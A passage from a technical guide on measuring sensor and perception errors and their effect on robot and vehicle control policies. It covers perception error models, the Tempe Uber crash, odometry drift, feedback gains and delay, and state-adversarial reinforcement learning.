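The latency column should include the spread as well as the average, because a camera that usually takes 60 milliseconds may occasionally take 200. For each failure mode, the builder should note how often it occurs, how long it lasts and what value the policy receives in the meantime. A frozen reading looks like a reading from a steady robot, while a default value such as −1 is easy to recognise if it appeared in the policy's training.

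Some errors affect several channels at once. A hard footfall shakes the gyroscope, blurs the camera image and may make a foot slip within the same tenth of a second. Separate tests of each sensor cannot show this, so the record should also include at least one run of the robot doing its real job, with every channel logged against a common clock. Each entry needs the sensor's serial number, the software version, the filter settings, the date and the source of the figure (data sheet or measurement). After a repair, a crash or a software update, the builder should measure the affected channels again.

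## Measuring the errors of perception modules

Many policies receive estimates from perception modules instead of raw sensor readings. A driving policy usually gets a list of nearby objects, each with a position, a size, a speed and a class such as "pedestrian", and a walking robot's policy may get an estimate of the robot's own speed. A bias, a standard deviation and a correlation time describe most gyroscope errors, but they can't describe a perception module's failure to detect a pedestrian.

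### How these errors differ from sensor noise

In *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) distinguish four kinds of error in an object list. The software can miss a real object, report one that doesn't exist, assign the wrong class, or get a property such as position or size wrong. Tracking software follows each object over time by linking detections from successive *frames* (single camera images or lidar sweeps). It can introduce a fifth kind of error by swapping the identities of two objects. If two pedestrians pass one metre apart and the tracker swaps them between frames a tenth of a second apart, each appears to jump sideways at 10 m/s.

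The rate of these errors depends on the scene. For a camera with a focal length of 640 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide covers about 109 by 32 pixels at 10 metres, but only 22 by 6 at 50 metres. The machine's own motion makes detection harder, since the 13-pixel blur from a turn at 2 radians per second is twice the width of that distant person. A parked van can hide the person completely. These conditions usually last for many frames, and successive images look almost the same, so a detector that misses someone in one frame will probably miss them in the next.

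A detector can also output a wrong position that looks plausible, unlike a default value such as −1. Detectors give each object a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the software discards objects below a threshold. But the network computes the score from the same image as the position, and an image that produces a wrong position can still produce a high score. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (Azhari, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem at a race in Abu Dhabi. When a nearby gate partly hid a more distant one, the detector could misplace the distant gate's corners with high confidence.

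An engineer can check the confidence scores by collecting all detections scored near 0.9 and counting how many are correct. About 90% should be, but the average can hide scores that are wrong for some kinds of object. Suppose 900 of 1,000 such detections are correct, but 100 of the 1,000 are partly hidden objects and only 50 of those are correct. The score is then far too high for partly hidden objects, which are the ones likely to emerge from behind something.

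### Comparing the object list with the truth

To count a perception module's errors, an engineer compares its list of objects with a more accurate one. People can make the accurate list by drawing boxes around the objects in recorded lidar scans, or motion-capture cameras can track markers on the objects. A program then pairs each reported object with a true one. The usual criterion is *intersection over union*, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Piazzoni and colleagues cite a benchmark that requires at least 0.7 for a car and 0.5 for a pedestrian.

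With this threshold, a single position error can count as two detection errors. If the detector places a car 4.5 metres long one metre too far ahead, the true and detected boxes share 3.5 metres of length and together cover 5.5. The ratio is 0.64, which is below the threshold, so the benchmark counts both a missed car and a false one. A policy that is following the car would still receive a car in the right lane, one metre out of place. For control, it is more useful to pair objects by distance, with a generous limit, and to record the position error separately.

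Benchmarks then summarise the counts as *recall*, the share of real objects that the detector finds, and *precision*, the share of reported objects that are real. Neither depends on the order of the frames, so they don't measure how long each error lasts.

### Ten missed frames in a row

Suppose a detector has a recall of 90% and runs at 10 frames per second. A car at 15 m/s travels 15 metres in ten frames. If misses are independent, the probability that the detector misses a pedestrian in ten given frames is

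0.1¹⁰ = 1 in 10 billion

If misses persist from frame to frame, the simplest model is a two-state *Markov chain*. In each frame the pedestrian is either "detected" or "missed", and the probability of each state in the next frame depends only on the current state. If a missed pedestrian stays missed with probability 0.8, a miss ends with probability 0.2 per frame and lasts 1/0.2 = 5 frames on average.

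The probability of going from detected to missed follows from the overall miss rate. In the long run, the pedestrian has to enter the missed state as often as they leave it:

0.9 × q = 0.1 × 0.2, so q = 0.022

The detector still misses 10% of all frames. But for ten misses in a row, the first frame has to be a miss and the state must then stay the same nine times:

0.1 × 0.8⁹ = 0.0134, or about 1 in 75

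That is more than 100 million times as likely as it would be if misses were independent. The table also gives the average time until a miss of ten or more frames begins, for a pedestrian who is always in view.

| | Independent misses | Persistent misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of frames missed | 10% | 10% |
| Average length of a miss | 1.1 frames | 5 frames |
| Ten given frames all missed | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 75 |
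| A miss of ten frames or more begins every | 35 years | 37 seconds |

Fitting the chain to a log only requires counting. If the log contains 1,000 missed frames and another miss follows 800 of them, the probability of staying missed is 0.8. However, the chain assumes that a run of misses is equally likely to end at every frame, however long it has lasted. Real runs may be a mixture of one-frame flickers and long gaps behind parked vans. If 90% of runs last one frame and the rest last 41 frames on average, the average is still 5 frames. But about 3% of these runs last at least 50 frames, compared with 0.002% in the fitted chain. The engineer should therefore plot the run lengths in the log against those that the chain generates, and add a third state for long gaps if the two differ.

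Persistence also complicates estimates of how often a vehicle will crash. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, multiply the rate of severe perception errors by the probability that the traffic makes such an error dangerous. (MTBF stands for mean time between failures, where a failure is a collision.) They estimated that probability at about 20% for missed vehicles, using 150 hours of drone recordings over German motorways. They then ran a lidar detector with a recall of around 90% on 1.4 hours of recorded driving and found three severe misses, which lasted 17 frames in total, or more than a second each on average at five frames per second.

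Oboril and colleagues treat each of the 17 frames as a separate error, which gives 12.1 errors per hour and a collision about every 25 minutes. Counting the three misses instead gives a collision every 2.3 hours with the same formula. They acknowledge that their model treats one miss of 500 frames like 100 misses of five frames, and they planned to add duration. Neither figure is a realistic crash rate, because both assume that every missed vehicle was standing still and that the car was driving at the speed limit, and both rest on only three misses by a single academic detector. The example mainly shows how much the result depends on whether one counts frames or misses.

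### The world plus an error

A *perception error model* generates errors like these in a simulator. Simulating every laser pulse and camera pixel takes a lot of computing power, and the perception software then has to process the artificial data as well. An error model replaces both steps. Piazzoni and colleagues write it as

perceived objects = W + E

response = DP(W + E)

where W is the true list of objects, E is the error and DP is the driving policy, which can be learned or hand-written. "Plus" is meant loosely, since E can also remove an object from the list or add one. The simulator already has W, so the model only has to produce E.

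The model has three parts. The first describes the statistics of the errors and how they vary over time, for example with a Markov chain for missed detections and a distribution for position errors. The second divides the vehicle's surroundings into zones, because errors depend on distance and on which sensors cover an area. The space ahead, which both camera and lidar cover, might be one zone, and a blind spot beside the rear wheel another. The third accounts for conditions such as darkness or fog, which can be continuous variables in the model or each have their own error statistics.

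Piazzoni and colleagues propose fitting the error model by regression to logs that contain both the true object list and the perceived one. In the simplest version, an engineer counts the transitions between detected and missed separately for each zone, class and condition, and measures the position errors in the frames with a detection. Data quickly become scarce, because twelve zones, two classes and three lighting conditions require 72 Markov chains, and the logs may contain only a few misses for a rare combination such as a pedestrian far to the side at night. The fitted model is also valid only for one version of the perception software and for driving that resembles the logs. For example, a new policy that follows other cars more closely will have more objects hidden from view than the old one did.

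In the 2020 experiments, Piazzoni and colleagues wrote the error models by hand instead of fitting them, and varied their settings to see which errors cause collisions. They used the LGSVL driving simulator and Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving software, whose planner is not a learned policy. They bypassed Apollo's perception software and gave its planner the true objects with the chosen error added. They ran each experiment at least 30 times because the errors were random.

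In the first scenario, the car followed another vehicle to a red light. The vehicle ahead drove at an average of 7, 10 or 15 m/s, and a two-state Markov chain intermittently removed it from the object list. The tests varied the share of time in each state from 0 to 100% and the average time before a switch between states up to 10 seconds. More frequent detection reduced collisions up to a detection rate of about 75%, beyond which the success rate stayed the same. The length of the gaps had a much larger effect. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if every gap was short enough.

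The second scenario had a pedestrian who either stood in the road or walked across it. The researchers added independent Gaussian noise to the pedestrian's position, with a standard deviation of up to 12% of the distance and 1.5 degrees of direction. At 30 metres, that is up to 3.6 metres along the line of sight and 0.8 metres across it. With the standing pedestrian, the system failed even when the position was exact, so better perception would not have helped. The walking pedestrian was a better test of the errors, and larger noise made the car's behaviour less consistent but hardly less safe.

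A different error endangered the walking pedestrian. The detector found them in every frame, but the tracker sometimes treated them as a new object. Speed is the change in position between frames, so a new object has no speed yet. When the probability of losing the track approached 50% per frame, the average track lasted only two frames. Apollo could not predict that the pedestrian would walk into its path, and it did not brake. Equally frequent short interruptions were fairly harmless when the car followed another vehicle, because that vehicle was already in its lane and its position was enough to justify braking.

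These results apply to Apollo 3.5 and to invented errors, and a learned policy with memory might handle gaps better or worse. But the method works with any policy that reads an object list, because the error model changes only that list. Swift's developers trained the racing drone's policy on perception errors fitted to real flights, and some stability proofs rely on similar models.

### The crash in Tempe

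Piazzoni and colleagues designed the lost tracks to imitate a real accident. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its *Vehicle Automation Report* lists what the software calculated in the seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at about 45 miles per hour (20 m/s).

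| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other, meaning unknown (from lidar) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
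| 1.5 | Unknown | Static, partly in the car's path |

The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the system reported no sensor faults on that trip. The errors came from the software, which predicted an object's path from the object's recent positions and a "goal" that depended on its class. For example, a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally had the goal of following that lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. It then could not calculate that she was moving sideways, so it treated her as stationary or assumed she would travel along the left lane. None of its predictions put her in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before the impact.

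The planner normally limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. Within these limits, a stop from 20 m/s takes about 42 metres, a distance the car covered in 2.1 seconds at that speed. The radar had therefore detected her early enough for a normal stop, but the software placed her in the car's path too late for one.

According to the NTSB's final report, the system determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. It then suppressed planned braking for one second, as designed, because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If normal braking could no longer prevent the collision, the system would only sound a warning and slow down gradually, relying on the human operator to intervene. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.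 Volvo's own emergency braking was inactive during the test.

The crash is a well-documented example of a real perception error, although perception was only one of several causes. The wrong class and the missing speed occurred together on the same object, repeatedly, over more than three seconds. Independent noise on position and speed would almost never produce such a sequence. A metric that counts an object as found whatever its class would have given the system a good score, because the system kept tracking her until the crash. The crash is not evidence about how a learned policy responds to changing classes, because the planner in this car followed hand-written rules.

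A learned policy given the same object list would also have lacked her speed. A policy with memory might have inferred her movement from her successive positions, but only if its training had included lost tracks. An engineer can test this by replaying the sequence in a simulator. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep the tracking history. Fortune (2019) reports Uber's own assessment, given to the NTSB, that the new version would have identified her correctly and started to brake more than four seconds before the impact.

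### Errors that change the decision

A detector that scores better on benchmarks can still make a vehicle drive worse. One reason is that most benchmarks count a missed car behind the vehicle the same as one in front, though it usually matters less. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) develops a more general way to separate the errors that influence a decision from those that don't.

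They assume a planner that assigns a *utility*, a number for how good the outcome is, to each action in each possible state of the world. The perception module supplies a probability for each state. For each action, the planner multiplies the utility in each state by the probability of that state and adds up the results. It then chooses the action with the highest total. This total is the inner product of two vectors, one containing the probabilities and the other the action's utilities. To compare two actions, the planner therefore needs only the probabilities and the difference between the two utility vectors.

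Li and Yang illustrate this with a car 2 metres wide in the middle of a road 6 metres wide. A traffic cone stands somewhere on a line across the road ahead. Driving on has a utility of −10 if the car hits the cone and 0 otherwise. Braking hard has a utility of −5 wherever the cone is. The cone is actually at the left edge of the road, 2 to 3 metres from the centre, but the perception module places it 0 to 1 metre left of the centre, in front of the car. The table divides the road into six strips, each 1 metre wide.

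| Strip (metres from the centre) | −3 to −2 | −2 to −1 | −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability of the cone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Perceived probability | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Error (perceived − true) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Utility of driving on minus braking | 5 | 5 | −5 | −5 | 5 | 5 |
| Planning-critical part of the error | −⅓ | −⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | −⅓ | −⅓ |
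| Planning-invariant part of the error | −⅔ | ⅓ | ⅔ | −⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |

With the true position, driving on has a utility 5 higher than braking. The inner product of the error and the utility difference is (−1 × 5) + (1 × −5) = −10, so with the perceived position, driving on has a utility 5 lower than braking, and the car brakes hard unnecessarily.

The *planning-critical error* is the part of the error that points along the utility difference. It equals the utility difference multiplied by −10/150, where −10 is the inner product and 150 (6 × 25) is the squared length of the utility difference. The remainder, the *planning-invariant error*, is at right angles to the utility difference, so their inner product is zero and this part has no effect on the choice between these two actions. The squared lengths of the two parts are 2/3 and 4/3, so the planning-critical part, which reversed the decision,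 makes up one third of the error's squared length.

An error's size in metres is a poor guide to its effect here. If the perception module placed the same cone at the right edge of the road, it would be wrong by 5 metres, but the inner product would be zero and the car would correctly drive on. If the cone stood between 1 and 2 metres left of the centre and the module misplaced it by 1 metre, into the car's path, the car would brake unnecessarily.

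A real planner compares many actions, so Li and Yang calculate how much a perception error reduces the best action's advantage over each alternative. The largest reduction is the score, called TIP, and a score nearer zero is better. In one test, a car approached a stationary vehicle at 14 m/s and could stop in about 30 metres. The worst place for the detector to miss the vehicle was 30 metres ahead, because at 20 or 25 metres the car would have hit it anyway. Two other scores in the comparison rated closer misses as worse. That rating has some merit, because a car that detected the vehicle at 20 metres and braked fully would still have reduced its impact speed from 14 to roughly 9 m/s. A utility function that treats all collisions alike leaves out that benefit, and TIP can only be as good as the planner's utilities.

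Li and Yang also compared TIP with conventional scores on a real lidar detector. Over 15 rounds of training, a standard detection score tended to keep rising, while TIP hardly improved after the seventh round, and some models from the middle of training were better for driving than the last one. A second detector did better than the original on a score that emphasises nearby objects (0.852 against 0.843) but worse on TIP (−11.7 against −10.5). The second detector used a single lidar sweep, so it estimated speeds poorly, which the score for nearby objects did not measure.

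The researchers then chose 258 pairs of scenes that TIP and another score ranked differently, and asked ten human drivers which error was worse. The drivers agreed with TIP in 82% of the pairs where it differed from the standard detection score, but in only 61% of those where it differed from PKL, which measures how much an error changes the planned motion.

The division depends on the planner, so Li and Yang warn against comparing scores across planners. The division also needs a utility for each action, which many learned policies don't provide. For one neural planner, they instead used the probability it assigned to each motion. Reinforcement learning often trains a second network to estimate each action's future reward. Those estimates could serve as utilities, but their errors would distort the result. A more direct test is to run the policy on the true and the perceived object lists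 in the same simulated scene and compare the outcomes.

### Odometry and drift

State estimators don't lose or swap objects, but their errors can build up. *Odometry* means estimating position by adding up small movements. *Leg odometry* gets each movement from the legs, as in the walking-robot example, usually with help from an IMU. *Visual-inertial odometry* combines an IMU with a camera and tracks how points in the scene shift from image to image. In both cases, each small error remains in the sum, so the estimated position drifts away from the true one. To correct the drift, the robot needs a landmark at a known position or a place that it recognises.

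Researchers mainly report drift either as the final position error in percent of the distance travelled or as the *absolute trajectory error*. For this second measure, they align the estimated path with the true one as closely as possible and take the root mean square of the remaining distances.

*AirLeg* (Xu, Hu et al., 2026) compared 19 odometry methods on recordings of a four-legged ANYmal robot in forests, snow, cities and industrial sites. A surveying instrument measured the robot's true position by tracking a prism mounted on it. Leg odometry never failed completely, but its drift grew from about 0.5% of the distance travelled on normal ground to 1.4–7.3% on slippery or soft ground. Methods with cameras were accurate in good conditions but could fail badly. In a dark building with little visible texture, the camera stream dropped out twice, for 14 and 15 seconds, and every vision-based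 method, with or without an IMU, either failed or was wrong by more than 9 metres.

People pushed the robot about 27 metres across ice while it stood without moving its legs. Leg odometry therefore registered no motion and had errors of more than 4 metres. As with the sliding foot, the joint readings could all have been correct.

Xu and colleagues also tested ten methods on a cheap robot dog, a Unitree Go2, over a total of 1.8 kilometres. Leg odometry drifted by about 2.3% on average, and the best method with a camera and an IMU by 1.55%. Three other camera methods failed on the stairs. The IMU was much noisier when the robot walked than when it stood still, which affected the camera methods most. One older system that combined camera, IMU and legs drifted most, by 4.7%. They attribute the weakness of such systems to fixed noise settings, which give the leg speeds too much weight when feet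 slip. Adding sensors therefore doesn't guarantee a smaller error if the estimator's error model is wrong.

The paper's own system, AirLeg, drifted by 0.59%. It uses a neural network to estimate speed from the legs. The simulator used for training varied friction, ground softness, the motors and sensor noise, but still did not reproduce all of the real robot's errors. With a network trained only in this simulator, the system had an average error of 0.54 metres on the ANYmal recordings. Half an hour of data from the real robot reduced this to 0.23 metres, and three and a half hours to 0.19 metres.

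Fast flight makes visual-inertial odometry less reliable because images blur and the view changes quickly. Azhari and colleagues tested the open-source program OpenVINS on a racing drone with one camera and a cheap IMU. The absolute trajectory error averaged 1.04 metres over eight flights, ranging from about 0.5 metres on short tracks to 1.5 metres on longer ones. A drone 30 centimetres wide has 60 centimetres to spare on each side of a 1.5-metre gate, so errors of this size can easily cause a crash. Corrections based on the known positions of the gates reduced the average error to 0.56 metres. The reference paths were computed after the flights, starting from the output of OpenVINS, so they are less independent of the estimates being tested than motion capture would be.

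The team's third-place run reached about 43 km/h. *Learned Inertial Odometry for Autonomous Drone Racing* (Cioffi, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) reports that the same program failed completely at around 70 km/h, with an error of 98 metres on a drone in a motion-capture hall. Another standard program had an error of 47 metres, and a method that used known gates had an error of 0.48 metres. A neural network that estimated the drone's movement from its gyroscope and motor commands, without a camera, had an error of 0.56 metres, but it worked only on tracks from its training data. The two studies used different cameras and tracks, so speed may not explain the whole difference. Still, an error model fitted to flights at moderate speeds would not include errors close to 98 metres.

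A camera setting that helps one perception module can also harm another on the same machine. Azhari and colleagues shortened the exposure to reduce blur for the odometry, but the darker images made their gate detector less reliable. Engineers should therefore measure the errors of both modules with the same camera settings.

The effect of drift on a policy depends on which quantities the policy receives. A position error of several metres does not affect a walking policy that uses only its speed, but it does affect a racing drone that steers by its position. The drift percentage is also a poor measure of speed errors. At 1 m/s, a drift of 2% could come from a constant speed error of 2 cm/s, or from errors of 20 cm/s that last a tenth of a second and mostly cancel. The engineer should therefore log the estimated speed against motion capture at the same rate at which the policy reads it.

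Measuring position error over many short stretches is better than measuring it only at the end of a run. Azhari and colleagues compared odometry programs over stretches of 5 to 50 metres. The log should also include the moments when the estimator corrects its estimate. If it detects a gate and removes half a metre of drift within one 20-millisecond step, a policy that compares successive positions receives an apparent speed of 25 m/s, even though the new position is more accurate than the old one.

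## Working out what an observation error does to the control loop

When a controller acts on a wrong reading, its action moves the machine, and the next reading includes the result. Because of this feedback, the harm depends on how strongly the controller reacts, how long the error lasts and how old the reading is. A loop with one position and one action can be solved exactly and includes most of these effects.

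### One position and one gain

A cart on a rail should stay at position zero. Ten times a second, its controller reads the position and moves the cart by −k times the reading, where k is the *gain*. If the true position is x and the observation error is e, the reading is x + e and the next position is:

next x = x − k(x + e) = (1 − k)x − k·e

With k = 0.5 and exact readings, the cart halves its distance from zero at every step.

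Suppose e is jitter with a standard deviation of s. Each new error is independent of the current position, so the variances of the two terms add up. Once the position variance V has settled, it is the same before and after a step:

V = (1 − k)²V + k²s², so V = k·s² / (2 − k)

For s = 10 cm, the cart's position has a standard deviation of 5.8 cm at k = 0.5 and 2.3 cm at k = 0.1. With a low gain, the position depends on many past readings, whose errors partly cancel.

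A bias doesn't cancel out, because the cart comes to rest where the reading is zero, at x = −e. A bias of 10 cm therefore displaces it by 10 cm at any gain. A lower gain only slows the displacement: the cart covers 90% of the distance in 4 steps at k = 0.5 and in 22 steps at k = 0.1. A better controller with the same sensor could not correct this, because a cart at zero with a bias of 10 cm produces the same readings as a cart at 10 cm with no bias. If the error drifts by 1 mm per step, the resting point moves with it and the cart trails that point by 1 mm / k, so after 1,000 steps the cart is about a metre from zero.

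Many real errors lie between jitter and bias. Let ρ be the correlation between one error and the next, which for a Gauss–Markov process is exp(−Δt / T). The position variance is then:

V = k·s² / (2 − k) × [1 + ρ(1 − k)] / [1 − ρ(1 − k)]

The table compares three errors of the same size.

| Observation error of 10 cm | Displacement at k = 0.5 | Displacement at k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Jitter | 5.8 cm | 2.3 cm |
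| Correlation time of 20 steps | 9.7 cm | 8.2 cm |
| Constant bias | 10 cm | 10 cm |

At the lower gain, an error that lasts about two seconds does more than three times as much harm as jitter with the same standard deviation. A simulator that draws noise independently at each step therefore makes a slow, cautious controller look much better than it is.

A frozen reading is worse than any of these. If the sensor sticks at 10 cm and k is 0.5, the controller moves the cart 5 cm in the same direction at every step, or half a metre per second, until the sensor recovers.

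### Pushes and delays

So far, a low gain has only had advantages. It costs something once the cart also receives random pushes, for example from wind or an uneven rail. If the pushes have a standard deviation of p per step, the variance under jitter becomes:

V = (k²s² + p²) / [k(2 − k)]

With p = 5 cm and s = 10 cm, the standard deviation is 11.7 cm at k = 0.1, because the controller corrects each push too slowly. It falls to its minimum of 8.0 cm at k = 0.39 and rises to 8.2 cm at k = 0.5.

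In a simulator with exact readings, s is zero and the best gain is 1, which cancels each push in one step and leaves a standard deviation of 5 cm. Reinforcement learning in that simulator would find a gain close to 1. On the real cart, the same gain leaves a standard deviation of 11.2 cm, which is 40% more than the lowest achievable.

Latency makes a high gain dangerous. If the reading is d steps old, the controller subtracts k times an earlier position:

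next x = x − k × (x from d steps ago)

Take k = 1, one step of delay and a cart that has been at 10 cm for two steps. Its next positions are 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 and 10 cm, and the pattern repeats forever. To find the stability limit in general, one looks for solutions of the form x = zᵗ, where t is the step number. With one step of delay, this gives z² − z + k = 0. The product of the two roots is k, and at high gains the roots are a complex pair of equal size, so the swings die out only if k is below 1. The same method gives a limit for every delay:

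highest stable k = 2 sin(π / (4d + 2))

| Delay in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest stable gain | 2 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.45 |

A gain of 1 was best in the simulator, but with a two-step delay, like that of the camera described earlier, it would make the cart swing further and further, even if every reading were exact when taken.

Delay also amplifies the effect of jitter well before the loop becomes unstable. At k = 0.9, jitter of 10 cm displaces the cart by 9 cm without delay and by 24 cm with one step of delay. At k = 0.1, the same delay increases the displacement only from 2.3 to 2.4 cm. Smoothing a noisy reading can therefore be counterproductive, because the filter adds delay and the engineer may have to lower the gain to keep the loop stable.

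Engineers measure how far a loop is from such limits with *stability margins*. The *gain margin* is the range of factors by which one can multiply every action without making the loop unstable, and the *delay margin* is how much delay one can add. With k = 0.39 and two steps of delay, the cart's loop stays stable only if the motor is at most 1.6 times as strong as designed. *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2019) describes an experiment for estimating the delay margin from data, without a model of the machine. An engineer can test a neural policy in a similar way in a simulator, by increasing the delay or scaling the actions until the robot falls.

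### Separating estimation from control

The cart's best gain of 0.39 is also the weight a Kalman filter would give each reading for the same pushes and jitter. After each move, the filter predicts a position of zero, so its new estimate is 0.39 times the reading. The controller then moves the cart by the full estimate, as it would if the estimate were exact.

In *linear quadratic Gaussian* (LQG) problems, the motion is linear, the noise is Gaussian, and the cost adds up squared deviations and squared actions. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman and Seiler, 2018) reviews the optimal controller for these problems, which consists of a Kalman filter and a set of gains that multiply its estimate. An engineer can compute the filter without knowing the cost, and the gains without knowing the noise. Control theorists call this the *separation principle*.

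The principle assumes an exact model of the machine. When the controller receives the true state, the optimal gains tolerate large modelling errors, such as motors losing up to half their strength. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no such tolerance is guaranteed when a Kalman filter supplies an estimate of the state instead. It proved this with a two-state example in which the optimal controller can have arbitrarily small margins for error.

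If the real motors are slightly stronger than the filter's model of them, each action moves the machine further than the filter predicts. The controller then acts on a wrong estimate, and the errors in the estimate and in the motion can amplify each other. *doyle counterexample*, a set of notes on a Norwegian university's website, compares three controllers for Doyle's system. The third is a PID controller, a simple standard type that uses the current deviation, its accumulated sum and its rate of change.

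| Controller | Stable range of motor strength (1 = as designed) | Extra delay tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal gains, true state | 0.47 to unlimited | 0.27 s |
| Optimal gains with a Kalman filter | 0.92 to 1.06 | 0.13 s |
| PID controller | 0.33 to unlimited | 0.08 s |

The small gain margin is a property of the optimal controller, since the PID controller also lacks the true state and still works with motors at a third of their strength. But the PID controller tolerates less delay than the LQG controller, so a good margin against one kind of error is not evidence of a good margin against another.

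Reinforcement learning can also produce a controller that tolerates little error in motor strength. Venkataraman and Seiler trained a small linear policy with memory on a version of Doyle's system with ten steps per second, without giving it a model of the motion. The policy performed 8.3% worse than the optimal controller and was stable only for motor strengths between 0.963 and 1.011. The optimal controller was stable over an even narrower range, from 0.980 to 1.0007. Stronger random pushes did not help, because they enter the loop from outside, while a wrong motor strength changes the loop itself. They also narrowed the optimal controller's stable range. Varying the motor strength at random during training widened the policy's stable range but made its performance somewhat worse.

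Doyle's result rules out a minimum margin shared by all LQG controllers, but each stable one still has some tolerance. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) derives a limit on the model error that a particular LQG loop can tolerate. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) shows that fragile problems can also need far more training data. It proves a lower limit on the extra cost of any linear controller learned from a large set of recordings. In an example modelled on Doyle's, σ sets both the variance of the sensor noise and the penalty on actions. The limit grows as σ^(−3/2) as σ shrinks, so if σ is 100 times smaller, the learner needs about 1,000 times as much data for the same extra cost. Giving the policy a stack of past observations, a common remedy for incomplete readings, does not avoid this limit.

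Neither separation nor Doyle's result applies directly to a neural policy on a real robot. Separation fails because the best action in a nonlinear problem depends on how uncertain the estimate is. Suppose a walking robot estimates that a foothold is 2 cm inside the edge of a step, with a standard deviation of 3 cm. A controller that treats the estimate as exact puts the foot there and misses the step about one time in four. A better controller would aim further inside the edge.

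Doyle's margins apply to linear loops, in which the same change in gain causes instability whatever the machine is doing. A neural policy reacts more strongly in some states than in others, so a robot may tolerate stronger motors while standing but fall when it turns. The policy's margins could be better or worse than those of an LQG controller. But LQG problems are a special case of reinforcement learning with partial observations, so maximising the reward does not guarantee any margin, and engineers have to measure it. They can also estimate a policy's local gain by shifting one entry of the observation slightly and dividing the change in the action by the shift.

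Some neural policies tolerate jitter very well. Paris, Beneddine and Dandois (2020), in *Robust flow control and optimal sensor placement using deep reinforcement learning*, trained a policy to reduce the drag on a cylinder in a simulated flow, using two small jets and 12 pressure sensors. The policy reduced drag by 18.4% with exact readings, and still by 17.8% when they added independent Gaussian noise more than five times as large as the pressure variations it relied on. They attribute this to feedback, which corrects a wrong action at the next step, and suggest that the independence of the errors also helped. The cart behaves the same way under jitter. Paris and colleagues did not test a lasting offset in the pressure readings, which would be a harder test.

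### Averaging over errors or assuming the worst

One of two common ways to define the best policy under uncertain readings is to use a POMDP, which averages over the possible errors according to their probabilities. The best policy then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. Rare errors have little influence on this choice unless they greatly reduce the reward, and the quality of the policy depends on how accurate the probabilities are.

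The *state-adversarial MDP* of Zhang and colleagues replaces the probabilities with a set. To an ordinary MDP with discount factor γ, it adds a set B(s) for each state s, which contains every reading that the policy might receive there. For the cart, B(x) could contain all readings within 10 cm of x. An imaginary adversary chooses a reading ŝ from B(s), the policy π selects an action based on ŝ, and the machine moves on from its true state s. The value of a policy is its total discounted reward under the most harmful choices:

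V(s) = minimum over ŝ in B(s) of the expected [reward + γ·V(next state)], with the action drawn from π(· | ŝ)

For a given policy, applying this equation repeatedly converges to the worst-case value. Finding the best policy is harder, and Zhang and colleagues use a three-state example to prove that one may not exist. If the states are rooms, the policy can stay in each room or move on to the next. Moving earns one point in room 1, staying earns one point in rooms 2 and 3, and everything else earns nothing. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary can report any room. With exact readings, the best policy earns a point at every step, for a value of 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. The table gives the worst-case values.

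| Policy | Start in room 1 | Start in room 2 | Start in room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy for exact readings | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The best policy for exact readings earns nothing, because the adversary can always report a room that triggers the wrong action. A policy that chooses its action by coin toss ignores the reading, so the adversary cannot influence it. No policy is optimal, meaning at least as good as every other policy from every starting room. To earn 100 from rooms 2 and 3, a policy must stay whatever the reading is, but then it earns nothing from room 1, where the coin toss earns 50.

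The proof covers policies that are *stationary*, meaning their rule never changes, and *memoryless*, meaning their action depends only on the current reading. The proof matters less in practice than it may seem, because a designer who knows how often the robot starts in each room can compare the policies' averages. If the robot starts in each room equally often, "always stay" averages 67 and the coin toss averages 50.

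Memory can also help. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, note that the problem becomes a POMDP once the adversary's behaviour is fixed. In their grid-world example, the adversary could repeatedly send a memoryless policy into a trap by shifting the reported position by one cell. The policy was an exact table, so the weakness did not come from a neural network's approximation errors. A policy with eight memory states almost eliminated the effect of the same adversary.

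### The value-loss bound

Zhang and colleagues also limit how much an adversary can reduce the value of a given policy. Their bound uses the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Let D be the largest such distance between the policy's actions for a true state and for any reading in its set. Then:

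loss of value ≤ α × D, where α = 2 [1 + γ / (1 − γ)²] × largest reward

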